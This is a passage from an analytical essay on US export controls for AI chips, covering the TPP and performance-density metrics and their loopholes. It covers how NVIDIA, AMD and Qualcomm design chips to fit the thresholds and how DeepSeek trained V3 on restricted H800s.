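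The same chip is also evidence of how BIS treats disabled units. AMD builds the MI325X with 320 computing units and enables 304 of them. If BIS counted all 320, the TPP would be about 21,900 and the chip would be over the limit. BIS must therefore be counting only the units enabled in the product as sold, although its definition refers to "all processing units" and to the highest rate "theoretically possible".

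Counting only working units is reasonable if the vendor has disabled the others permanently, for example by blowing fuses on the die. But a vendor could instead disable units in firmware, the software built into the chip, and later restore them with an update. BIS does not distinguish between the two methods in its notes on TPP. It could close the gap by adding a sentence that counts any unit the vendor or customer could switch back on.

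### Sparsity, short numbers and clock speeds

If a chip can process both dense and sparse matrices, BIS requires the exporter to calculate TPP from the dense rate. This rule prevents the most obvious way of confusing the calculation, which is to mix the two rates. Using NVIDIA's sparse rates, which require at least two of every four neighbouring numbers to be zero, would double the H100's TPP to 31,664.

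This is the one place where BIS chose the lower of two available figures. There is a good theoretical argument for that choice. Hawkins and Vuduc treat computing as the processing of information, and multiplying by a number known to be zero produces no information, so a chip should get no credit for it. But a customer whose network has enough zeros in the right places will still finish the work sooner on a chip that skips them. A vendor could raise the share of multiplications its chip skips in a suitable network from half to three-quarters without changing its TPP. How much this matters depends on how well developers can train networks with so many zeros.

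TPP is harder to compute for very short numbers. The usual rule of thumb that halving the bit length doubles the speed does not hold for all of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which support 4-bit formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300, NVIDIA's top chip of 2025, at 4,500 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and 14,000 for 4-bit numbers, or 3.1 times as many. Its TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

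Because exporters have to use the highest value, NVIDIA could not report the B300's TPP as 36,000, its value at 8 bits. The choice of bit length greatly affects comparisons between countries. The MIT team calculated that the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the H200, the best NVIDIA chip that China could buy after the US relaxed its policy in December 2025. At 8 bits, the ratio would be about 2.3.

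However, a vendor can still design a chip around short numbers. Under a TPP limit of 4,800, a chip can perform 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 1,200 trillion at 4 bits. If a model works equally well at both precisions, a customer gets four times as much useful work from the 4-bit chip for the same TPP. Developers already run many trained models at 4 bits, but training at that precision is harder because small rounding errors build up. A TPP limit is therefore looser for running models than for training them. BIS could give 4-bit operations more weight, but it would then have to judge how useful they are, which would change as developers got better at using them.

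Multiplying by bit length has at least some theoretical support. Hawkins and Vuduc show that their measure, the maximum information that can pass through a calculation, is close to TPP when the inputs are evenly spread over all possible values. Earlier US measures had more trouble accounting for bit length. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the government abandoned one that counted millions of theoretical operations per second and gave credit for short numbers.

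Some networks use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so a chip can run them by adding, subtracting or skipping values, without multiplying. BIS defines TPP only in terms of the calculation A × B + C, and it's unclear whether a circuit that only adds would count. If it did, the exporter would have to use the bit length of the longer input, which might be 8 or 16 bits, so the small weights would not lower the chip's TPP.

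On clock speed, BIS starts by requiring exporters to calculate the highest processing rate theoretically possible. NVIDIA's published rates already use the boost clock. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a GPU can hold this speed only for a limited time before it gets too hot and has to slow down. A vendor can't reduce a chip's TPP by citing the lower speed the chip sustains over a day of training.

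BIS also assumes the rate to be the highest one the manufacturer claims in its literature. This usually matches the theoretical maximum, but it wouldn't if a vendor lowered the maximum clock in firmware and published only the lower rate. BIS doesn't explain which figure would then take priority. A small reduction could be enough for a chip close to a limit, since a clock speed 1% higher would take the MI325X past 21,000. The January 2026 rule also requires applicants to report peak power, which gives officials another clue. A chip that draws much less power than the same design sold elsewhere may have been slowed down, and could perhaps be sped up again.

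The last loophole concerns chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, which avoids moving numbers to a separate processor. BIS includes "in-memory processors" in its list of covered products, but the control applies to circuits with "digital processing units", and some in-memory chips are analog. They represent numbers as voltages or currents and add them by joining wires. Such a chip has no obvious bit length for its internal arithmetic, and electrical noise makes its results less precise. The 2023 entry for computers does include analog ones, but only if they contain a chip that meets the limit in 3A090, so the exporter must still determine whether 3A090 covers the chip. The gap would become important if analog chips became a practical way to run large models, and BIS could close it now by deleting the word "digital" and specifying how to assign a bit length.

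### NVIDIA's 1,000-fold claim

NVIDIA's marketing is a good test of the formula because the company had an incentive to choose the most flattering rate. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that AI compute had increased 1,000-fold in eight years. According to IoT World Today's *Nvidia CEO Next Wave of AI Highlights Advances in Robotics*, he compared 19 teraFLOP/s on the company's 2016 Pascal GPUs with 20,000 on its new Blackwell chips.

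The division is correct, since 20,000 / 19 is about 1,050. But the Pascal rate is for dense 16-bit numbers, and the Blackwell rate is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Blackwell can train GPT-4 in 10 days* (2024) reported that much of the gain came from reducing precision.

The Pascal chip has a TPP of 19 × 16 = 304. For the Blackwell chip, an exporter would halve the rate to remove sparsity and multiply by 4 bits, for a TPP of 10,000 × 4 = 40,000. That is about a 130-fold increase. The increase in NVIDIA's own figures is eight times larger because they include a factor of two from sparsity and a factor of four from using shorter numbers.

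Del Sozzo and colleagues recomputed the trend differently, comparing the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 at a fixed precision. For 16-bit work, they used the Tensor Core rate for chips with Tensor Cores and the 32-bit rate for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. They fitted an exponential curve to the data, with and without sparsity.

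The dense 16-bit rate grew by 62% a year, doubling about every 1.4 years. With sparsity it grew by 73% a year, and Huang's comparison implies 138% a year. Over eight years, these growth rates compound to increases of roughly 48-fold, 80-fold and 1,000-fold. The team's curve for only the best chip in each year rose slightly faster, by 69% a year without sparsity, or about 65-fold over eight years.

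These numbers are all well below the 130-fold increase in TPP, and the start date explains part of the difference. In 2017, a year after Pascal, NVIDIA introduced Tensor Cores, which raised 16-bit performance several times over in one generation. That year's chip, the V100, had a 16-bit rate of 125 teraFLOP/s and a TPP of 2,000. The Blackwell chip's TPP is only 20 times the V100's, an increase of about 53% a year. TPP corrects for precision and sparsity, but a vendor can still choose which two chips to compare.

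*Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on NVIDIA's blog, made a similar claim before Huang did, describing a 1,000-fold improvement in a single GPU's performance at running AI models over a decade. The underlying chart, in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), goes from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. It labels all of them as 8-bit operations, though the K20X was a 32-bit chip. The K20X's TPP was about 126, so the H100's TPP of 15,832 is also roughly 125 times as high.

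NVIDIA's slides break the 1,000-fold gain down into factors of about 16 from better number formats, 12.5 from more complex instructions and 2.5 from improved manufacturing. A later version of the slides, on the National Academies website, attributes the remaining factor of two to sparsity. It also extends the chart to Blackwell's 20,000 and claims a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, with a further factor of two from using twice as much silicon.

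The factor of 16 for number formats is larger than the factor of four by which TPP adjusts for the move from 32 to 8 bits, probably because a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers it multiplies. Sixteen 8-bit multipliers would then fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier. TPP gives each 8-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 32-bit one, so a vendor that moves the same silicon from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers still gets four times the TPP. I think this is right for a measure of what the chip can do, because 8-bit operations are useful for AI, but it means that TPP does not hold precision constant in the way that the MIT study does.

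The 1,000-fold figure is still useful to a customer, since somebody who can run a model at 4 bits on a network full of zeros gets a speed-up from both the shorter numbers and the zeros. But the gain can't continue in the same way because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, numbers can't keep getting shorter.

### How TPP holds up as a limit

TPP is hard to misstate. Its inputs are mostly on public datasheets, and BIS assumes the highest rate the manufacturer claims, so a company that advertises a higher rate also raises its chip's TPP. An exporter could still use the wrong method by accident. The same BIS rule has a lower-level entry for less powerful processors that counts operations per second without multiplying by bit length. By that method the H100 would score 1,979 instead of 15,832, an error large enough that anyone who knows the chip would spot it.

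The check is weaker when vendors publish less. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's documents for its latest chips are less thorough than those for earlier chips, and had to infer some specifications. A vendor also has little reason to advertise the performance of a chip it sells only in China.

Designing to a TPP limit is easy, because a vendor can switch off computing units until the total is low enough. The H20, NVIDIA's reduced chip for China, has a TPP of about 2,370, based on the gap the MIT team calculated between it and the B300. That is just under 2,400, where one of the lower-tier limits in the 2023 rule starts. The limit did constrain the chip's arithmetic, since the H20 has only about 15% of the H100's TPP.

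A limit on total processing performance (TPP) does not constrain a chip's memory or its links to other chips. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and that memory is about 43% faster. This makes the H200 much better for work that spends most of its time waiting for memory, such as generating a chatbot's reply. NVIDIA's A800, a version of the A100 for China, had slower links to other chips but the same TPP as the A100, 4,992.

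Leaving out memory also matters more over time. In the MIT data, memory bandwidth grew by about 23% a year while dense 16-bit performance grew by 62%. The number of operations a chip could perform for each byte it fetched therefore rose by about a third every year, or more than ninefold over eight years. A TPP limit that reflected a chip's real speed fairly well in 2016 would reflect it much less well today, even if everyone reported TPP honestly.

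## Performance density and the best chip a rule allows

A limit on each chip's TPP does not limit how many chips a customer buys. The October 2022 version of ECCN 3A090 did not cover chips with a processing performance below 4,800, however fast their links to other chips were. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on a die of 814 square millimetres. A vendor could have used the same circuit design on a die of 240 square millimetres, with a TPP of about 4,670. Four of these chips would have had more processing power than one H100 and needed only 18% more silicon.

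In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by applicable die area. It wanted to stop buyers from combining many small data-centre chips to match a restricted one. It had also learned from press reports, public comments and the intelligence community that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

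Density helps here because cutting a die into pieces doesn't change it. Half an H100 has half the TPP on half the area, so its density is still 19.4, above the new limit of 5.92 for the most tightly controlled chips.

### Which silicon counts

BIS counts the area of all the logic dies in the chip that are made on a process with non-planar transistors. Logic dies do the computing, while memory dies only store data. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current rises above the silicon surface instead of lying flat, so the gate that switches it can wrap around several sides. Manufacturers moved to this design at around the 16 and 14 nm generations. Older 28 nm silicon is planar, so a vendor can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap 28 nm die to the package.

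It could, however, add a 12 nm die, which BIS doesn't require to do anything useful. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM about the economics of older manufacturing processes, estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs 2.11 times as much as a 12 nm one and a 3 nm wafer 2.62 times as much. The 12 nm padding would thus cost less than half as much per square millimetre as the silicon in a 5 nm chip.

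Memory could also add to the counted area. Counting the memory dies themselves would misstate the density, because they are not logic dies, but every stack of HBM sits on a base die that does contain logic. If the manufacturer makes that base die on a non-planar process, an exporter could argue that it counts. Six base dies of roughly 100 square millimetres each would increase the counted area of an H100-sized chip by about three-quarters. BIS could close both gaps by counting only the dies that hold the processing units included in TPP.

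### What the tiers allow

The 2023 rule has two levels of control for data-centre chips (other chips face only the 4,800 limit). At the upper level, the exporter needs a licence. At the lower level, it can use the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception, which requires it to notify BIS before the first shipment to China and wait 25 days while BIS and other agencies review the notice.

| TPP | Performance density | What the October 2023 rule required for China |
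|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |
| Anything else | | Nothing under this entry |

A vendor would read the table backwards, starting from the size of the die and asking how much TPP it can sell without a licence or a notice. Take a chip with a TPP of 2,399. It is one point under the 2,400 line, so it only has to keep its density below 3.2. Since 2,399 / 3.2 is 749.7, it needs about 750 square millimetres of counted silicon. One more point of TPP would bring the 1.6 limit into play and double the area needed to 1,500. Repeating this for every size of die gives the most that a vendor can sell freely:

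| Counted die area (mm²) | Highest TPP outside every tier |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Just under 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 | Just under 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 | Just under 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | Just under 1.6 × area |
| More than 3,000 | Just under 4,800 |

The bottom rows hardly matter. Lithography machines can print a die of at most about 860 square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would need four very large dies. A buyer could get almost the same TPP from two chips of 2,399 on half the silicon, so only a vendor with very cheap padding would build the bigger chip.

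The top row matters more, because BIS sets no density limit below a TPP of 1,600. At the H100's density, a chip with a TPP of 1,599 would measure 82 square millimetres. Ten of these chips would match an H100's TPP and use about the same silicon area. The workaround that BIS described in 2023 therefore still exists, although it now requires smaller chips. Each chip needs its own package, memory and network connection, and a customer training a large model would have to split the work across ten times as many chips.

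It is unclear whether a vendor could put the ten chips on one board. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that since October 2022 BIS has judged boards with several separately packaged chips by their combined figures. That is hard to reconcile with the single-chip test in the entry for computers and boards. If CSET is right, the vendor would have to sell the chips on separate boards, a small inconvenience.

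### The H20, L20 and L2

NVIDIA designed three data-centre chips for China to fit within these limits: the H20, L20 and L2. Del Sozzo and colleagues identify them as the best NVIDIA chips that China could buy under the 2023 rule, and put the B300's TPP at 23.6 times the H20's. The figures below for the L20 and L2 come from specifications that leaked in November 2023. The older chips are included for comparison.

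| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 |

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 line. The L20 has a smaller die, so the density limit applies instead, and its density is 1.9% below the limit of 3.2. The L2's die is too small for either approach, so NVIDIA kept its TPP 3.5% below 1,600, where the density limit stops applying. The three chips have very different die sizes, yet each falls just inside the limit that applies to it, which is clear evidence that NVIDIA designed them to the thresholds.

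The older chips also help explain the density limits. The A100's density is about 6.04, just above the 5.92 limit, so the upper tier covers the A100 and any chip that is at least as dense and has a TPP of 1,600 or more. The 3.2 limit is not far above the density of the 2017 V100.

The H20 has the same die as the H100, with most of its computing capacity switched off. When BIS calculates performance density, it counts the whole die in the area but, judging by its treatment of AMD's MI325X, leaves permanently disabled units out of the TPP. NVIDIA could therefore cut the density by 85% by disabling 85% of the H100's arithmetic, without a new design. *Defying Moore* puts the usual time from a chip's detailed logic design to working silicon at about 18 months, but NVIDIA's specifications for its three China chips were circulating within weeks of the rule.

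BIS could count only the area of working circuits, but it would have to decide which caches, wiring and controllers belong to a disabled core, and vendors would contest its decisions. BIS probably shouldn't make this change anyway, because a customer who buys a chip with disabled cores still gets a much weaker chip, and NVIDIA has to use a full-sized die to make it.

### What the extra silicon costs

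Matching the TPP of one H100 takes 6.7 H20s, or about 5,440 square millimetres of silicon instead of 814. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 of either die, so a factory has to process nearly seven wafers of H20s to match the computing power of one wafer of H100s. The customer also pays for nearly seven times as many packages, memory stacks and network connections, and has to house and power them.

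This cost constrains vendors because advanced wafers are scarce. When TSMC's lines are full, each H20 takes up capacity that could have produced an H100 for a customer elsewhere, probably at a higher price. The density limit makes that trade worse for the vendor. Under a limit on TPP alone, it could have sold small, dense chips to China and given up very little capacity.

The cost is easy to overstate, though. Some dies have too many defects to become H100s but still work well enough for an H20. The silicon in these chips costs NVIDIA almost nothing, since it would otherwise throw the dies away. A large order would soon use up the supply, but it could make the first batches cheap. A buyer with state backing may also be willing to pay several times the normal price for computing power, in which case a density limit would make its purchases much more expensive without preventing them.

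Ning (2025) notes in *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, that engineers have traditionally tried to get the most performance from the smallest die and the least power. A density limit gives them a reason to do the opposite. In *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, a talk at the Swiss university EPFL, Ning (2025) argued that the existing rules make chips more expensive to manufacture. Larger dies also use more wafers, which leaves fewer for other customers, and take more energy and materials to make.

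The January 2026 cap on the aggregate TPP of each product sent to China and Macau deals with substitution more directly. Ten small chips count the same as one large chip with the same total TPP, so a buyer gains nothing by switching. But the cap applies only to chips that need a licence, and the density tiers still help determine which ones do.

### Searching the permitted designs

The tables above show the highest TPP a vendor can sell without a licence, but they don't show the best chip. A designer who can't add arithmetic units will improve something else, and finding out how much that helps requires trying many designs. Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) did this for chips that run language models in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, which they describe as the first study of how the sanctions affect chip architecture.

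Ning and Wentzlaff first identified which parts of a design the rules limit: TPP, the bandwidth between a chip and other devices, and performance density. A designer could still change the speed and capacity of the main memory, the amount of fast memory on the die, and how the arithmetic units are grouped into cores. Ning and Wentzlaff then explored the designs that comply with the rules.

In a search like this, researchers describe each candidate chip with numbers such as core count, cache size and memory bandwidth. They discard any candidate that breaks a limit, estimate how fast the others would run the same workload, and compare the results. They use a model for the estimates because manufacturing thousands of chips would be too expensive.

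Ning had already worked on a tool for such estimates. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMCompass, which uses a description of a chip to predict how fast it will run a language model. Its mapper looks for the best way to divide and schedule the work on each design. Because the prediction doesn't depend on the vendor's software, a vendor could not lower it by holding back its best code.

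Ning and Wentzlaff found permitted designs that beat their baseline, a restricted chip, by 4% in prefill and 27% in decoding. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and in decoding it generates the reply one token at a time. Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, describe prefill as limited by computing speed and decoding as limited by memory. The rules limit computing speed, so a designer can do little about prefill but has much more freedom to improve decoding.

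In simulation, the best permitted chip ran language models slightly better than the restricted baseline. That is a bad result for the rule if the goal was to keep China from getting chips that run these models as well as the baseline, because the best permitted chip should then have been well behind. The result applies only to running models. Training a large model depends heavily on the links between chips, which the rules did limit.

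Ning and Wentzlaff's other main result is that adding architectural limits to a compute metric can make performance easier to predict. Chips with the same TPP, say 2,399, might differ widely in how quickly they answer a prompt because they have different memory and caches. When Ning and Wentzlaff added architectural limits to the theoretical compute figure, the spread of performance among the remaining designs was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical compute alone. If chips with the same TPP had response times spread over 40 milliseconds, a combined metric would at best reduce the spread to about 1 millisecond.

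A regulator needs a narrow spread, because when all the chips under a limit perform about the same, a vendor gains little by searching for the best permitted design. However, the 42.4 figure is a maximum, and other combinations of metric and workload will have done worse. A rule with several architectural limits is also harder for an exporter to apply. A designer might get round a limit on cache size by moving the cache onto a different die, which would reopen the argument over definitions.

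Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that a government could also choose architectural limits that leave a chip good at games but inherently poor at AI work. The government then wouldn't need to consider how the vendor markets the chip.

### Getting more from older silicon

If a limit holds density near the level of 2017, a vendor doesn't necessarily need the newest factory to reach it. *Defying Moore* gives some idea of how much a vendor loses by using an older one. The article compares 12 nm, which its authors chose because US restrictions on China begin at about that generation, with newer processes, and estimates the benefit of the newer process by dividing a program's running time into three parts:

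speed-up = 1 / (r_bw / s_bw + r_c / s_c + r_l / s_l)

r_c is the share of the time that depends on arithmetic speed, r_bw the share that depends on memory bandwidth, and r_l the share that depends on latency, the delay before each small step can begin. Each s is the speedup the new process gives that part of the work.

Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm lets a designer fit about 6.7 times as much arithmetic into the same area and run it about 2.2 times as fast, so the arithmetic speed-up, s_c, is 14.5. Memory bandwidth depends on the memory chips, so its speed-up, s_bw, is 1. The paper assumes that a typical language model spends 64% of its running time on arithmetic and 10% on latency, which leaves 26% for memory. If latency improves with the square root of the area, its speed-up, s_l, is about 2.6, and the overall speed-up is 2.9. The usual reading of Moore's law would suggest 8 for three generations.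 Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the overall speed-up only to about 3.3, because the time spent on memory doesn't shrink.

The best-case speed-up from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45 times. When tested on how much faster the A100 is than the V100 on six AI programs, the model overestimated the gain on five and got the other right. On the recommendation program, it predicted a gain of 1.8 times, but the measured gain was 1.2. If the model also overestimates the gain from newer processes, they are worth even less than 2.9 times.

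The article also argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform both the A100 and the H100. Its example, Galileo, leaves out hardware that deep learning doesn't need, such as 64-bit units and the large register files of a GPU, and it sends data to the cores that will need it before they request it. GPUs use only part of their peak performance on many AI operations, so a better design could get more work out of the same TPP. However, Galileo is the authors' own design, and they compare it with chips that customers have been using for years, so the case for it is much weaker than the case for the 2.9 figure.

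Two further assumptions matter for China. The paper assumes that a 12 nm chip can have the same memory as a 3 nm one, which is technically reasonable, but the United States has controlled HBM exports since December 2024. It also compares performance at the same die size, although it estimates that a circuit on 12 nm uses more than twice as much power as the same circuit on 5 nm. The results are most useful to a vendor that can buy HBM freely and whose customers have cheap electricity.

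An older process can also make it less expensive to comply with a density limit. The H20 needs 6.7 times as much silicon as the H100 for the same TPP. If a vendor could reach the H20's density of 2.9 on 12 nm, the wafers for that TPP would cost only about 3.2 times as much as the H100's, because each 12 nm wafer costs less than half as much. The V100 reached 2.5 on 12 nm even though it spent some of its area on 64-bit arithmetic, so 2.9 is probably achievable.

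### Qualcomm's chips for China

Vendors are still designing to these limits in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* reports that Qualcomm will bring all four of its Dragonfly data-centre product lines to China, including AI accelerators it is building to stay below the US limits. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Nikkei Asia, "We have versions of all of our products that comply with those guidelines."

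It's hard to tell from the outside how much Qualcomm is giving up. NVIDIA started from a chip far above the limits and switched most of it off, but Qualcomm's accelerators are mainly for running models, and some may fall under the limits without much cutting. Its AI250, due in 2027, has no HBM and instead places the memory close to the processor in a design Qualcomm calls HBC. A rule-writer who had searched only among chips with HBM would have missed the AI250.

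Customers are also designing chips to fit the limits. According to The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*, which cites Bloomberg, Qualcomm will supply TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, with millions of chips that fall within the US performance limits. Qualcomm will also help ByteDance mass-produce a chip that ByteDance designed itself and is keeping within the same limits.

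If each chip in this deal had a TPP of 2,399, a million of them would have as much processing power as about 150,000 H100s. The real chips may have a much lower TPP, but neither a TPP limit nor a density limit would stop ByteDance from ordering more to make up the difference. Any limit on quantity would have to come from silicon cost, factory capacity and electricity.

Chinese policy may limit sales more than US export limits do. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese authorities have pressed data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips locally, and have been steering ByteDance and other large companies towards Huawei and Cambricon. Low sales of a chip that is legal to export are therefore not evidence that the export limit works, and sales could rise quickly if Beijing changed its policy.

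### Running the search before issuing the rule

Before publishing a limit, BIS could search for the best chip a vendor could design under it. Officials would first have to choose a task, since a chip that is poor at training may be excellent at generating text. They would then list everything a designer can change, including quantities the draft rule doesn't mention, and look for the legal design that does the task best. In the earlier notation, that design is an estimate of c*(M), and comparing it with c₀, the best chip without the rule, would show what the rule would achieve.

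Even a very crude version would have been useful in October 2023. The draft tiers allowed a TPP of 2,399 on an 814-square-millimetre die, which is 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second. They placed no limit on memory, so a designer could at least keep the H100's, which delivers about 1.7 trillion numbers per second. The roofline formula then gives the speed of both chips for programs that do different amounts of arithmetic on each number they fetch:

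| Operations per number fetched | H100 (trillions per second) | Permitted chip, same memory | Permitted chip, memory 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 170 | 150 | 150 |
| 50 | 85 | 85 | 125 |

The rule removes 85% of the H100's speed in the first row and none in the last, where a vendor that fits faster memory can legally sell a chip about one and a half times as fast as the H100. NVIDIA gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. BIS sent chipmakers letters about memory bandwidth a year and a half after the rule.

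A proper search would include the links between chips, the cost of each design and the option of using several chips together. It would also have to cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, where the density limits don't apply. BIS has fewer chip designers than NVIDIA, but it could give the problem to a university group with a tool like LLMCompass, or pay a vendor's competitors to look for loopholes in the draft. It could run the search in private and publish the method afterwards, to avoid giving buyers time to stockpile.

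## Limits on bandwidth between chips and to memory

A chip with low arithmetic performance can still be fast if it gets its data quickly, so a vendor can make a fast chip within the limits on TPP and performance density. BIS has therefore also tried to limit data rates. It limited the bandwidth of links between chips in 2022, dropped that limit a year later, and has since turned to memory bandwidth.

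### Why a chip waits for data

The roofline formula caps a chip's speed at its peak arithmetic rate or at the rate its memory can feed it, whichever is lower. Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, extend the formula to chips with several levels of memory. Each level has its own ceiling, and the lowest ceiling sets the speed. Links to other chips also deliver data, so they add one more ceiling:

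speed ≤ min(P, B_mem × I_mem, B_link × I_link)

Each B is the rate at which numbers arrive by that route, and each I is how many operations the chip performs for each number that arrives. A TPP limit lowers only P, the peak arithmetic rate.

Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate text. To produce one token, a chip running a conventional model has to read every weight from memory, multiply it by a number and add the result to a total, which makes two operations per weight. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most about 48 tokens a second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

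Serving 32 users at once raises I_mem from 2 to 64, because the chip reads the weights once and uses them for everybody. The H100 needs an I_mem of nearly 600 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. That would take about 300 users, and after storing this model the chip has only 10 gigabytes left for all their conversations. Memory bandwidth limits prompt processing less, because the chip has the whole prompt from the start and can process its tokens together, so a 4,000-token prompt uses each weight 4,000 times.

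Training resembles prompt processing in this respect, since the chip works on large batches of existing text. The difficulty in training is that a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Developers can give each chip a different group of layers or split every layer across several chips (tensor parallelism). With tensor parallelism, the chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start.

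A rough calculation shows how close this comes to the limit. If a layer with 800 million weights that outputs 8,192 16-bit numbers per token is split across eight H100s, each chip performs about 0.2 billion operations per token, which takes 0.20 microseconds at peak speed. In the usual arrangement, each chip also sends about 57 kilobytes per token to the others. The H100's NVLink can send data at 450 GB/s (its 900 GB/s rating counts both directions), so the transfer takes 0.13 microseconds. At 200 GB/s each way, it would take 0.29 microseconds, longer than the computation.

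The size of the slowdown depends on whether the chip can calculate and communicate at the same time. Verhelst and colleagues point out that the formula's sharp corner appears only when the two overlap. If the chip does one after the other, the step takes the sum of the two times. In the example, the slower link makes the step about 40% longer with perfect overlap and almost 50% longer with none. However, chips rarely reach peak arithmetic speed, and at half of peak the slower link would not lengthen the overlapped step.

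Developers can also raise I in software by using shorter numbers, which Verhelst and colleagues list as one way to get more operations from each byte. If a developer stores the 70 billion weights in 4 bits instead of 8, the H100's ceiling rises from 48 to 96 tokens a second with the same memory. A limit set in bytes per second therefore becomes less restrictive as developers learn to use shorter numbers.

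### The A800 and the H800

The first version of ECCN 3A090 appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence for a chip if its processing performance was 4,800 or more and its transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, counting both directions, was 600 GB/s or more. The transfer rate excluded traffic to volatile memory, which includes a chip's main memory, so the entry did not limit memory bandwidth.

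Because the restriction applied only to chips that reached both figures, a vendor could avoid it by lowering either one. NVIDIA kept its chips' computing performance and reduced the bandwidth between them. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differed from the A100 only in its NVLink speed, which was 400 GB/s instead of 600. Adding 64 GB/s for PCIe gives 464 GB/s, well under the limit. NVIDIA modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, cutting NVLink from 900 to 400 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s with PCIe.

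NVIDIA did this openly with the A800. In a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, the company said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase addresses the wording of the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate. A vendor that slowed the links in firmware but could speed them up later would still have needed a licence. BIS dropped the "programmable" wording in 2023 along with the limit, although it would have been just as useful in the definition of TPP.

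The H800 also had lower 64-bit performance than the H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that bought H800s, attributed this to regulation too. The 3A090 entry can't have been the reason, since it used the precision with the highest score, which wasn't 64-bit. NVIDIA was presumably thinking of the separate limit on supercomputers, which counted 64-bit operations.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3, the language model it released in December 2024, on H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 chips in 256 servers of eight. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token.

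This design saves arithmetic but needs a lot of communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so every token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. This is a strange choice for a company with slow links, and DeepSeek had to do several things to make it work.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because the method was inefficient on the H800's NVLink. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling system called DualPipe, which performs the arithmetic for one batch of tokens while another batch is in transit. This moves the total time from the sum of the arithmetic and transfer times towards the longer of the two, which is what the roofline model assumes. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic on the slowest links.

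Eight InfiniBand network cards, each running at 400 gigabits per second, connected each H800 server to the others. That gave each chip 50 GB/s in each direction, a quarter of the speed of even the reduced NVLink. DeepSeek presents the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, but standard H100 servers had the same eight cards. A company with H100s would have met the same bottleneck between servers, so the export rule does not explain all of DeepSeek's communication problems.

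According to the technical report, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 blocks of computing units to manage communication, so about 15% of the chip's computing units were unavailable for arithmetic.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the whole training run at 2.788 million H800 hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips, and about $5.5 million. The dollar figure assumes a rent of about $2 per chip per hour and excludes the cost of buying a cluster and of DeepSeek's earlier research and failed experiments.

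If H100s had let DeepSeek use all 20 of those blocks for arithmetic, the run might have needed about 420,000 fewer hours, worth less than $1 million. This estimate overstates the export rule's effect in one respect, because a cluster of H100s would have needed some of the blocks for traffic between servers. It also misses part of the effect, because it leaves out the engineers' time and whatever DeepSeek would have done differently with faster chips. Still, the limit on links did not keep DeepSeek from training V3, which the survey describes as matching or beating GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

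### Why BIS dropped the limit, and what it gave up

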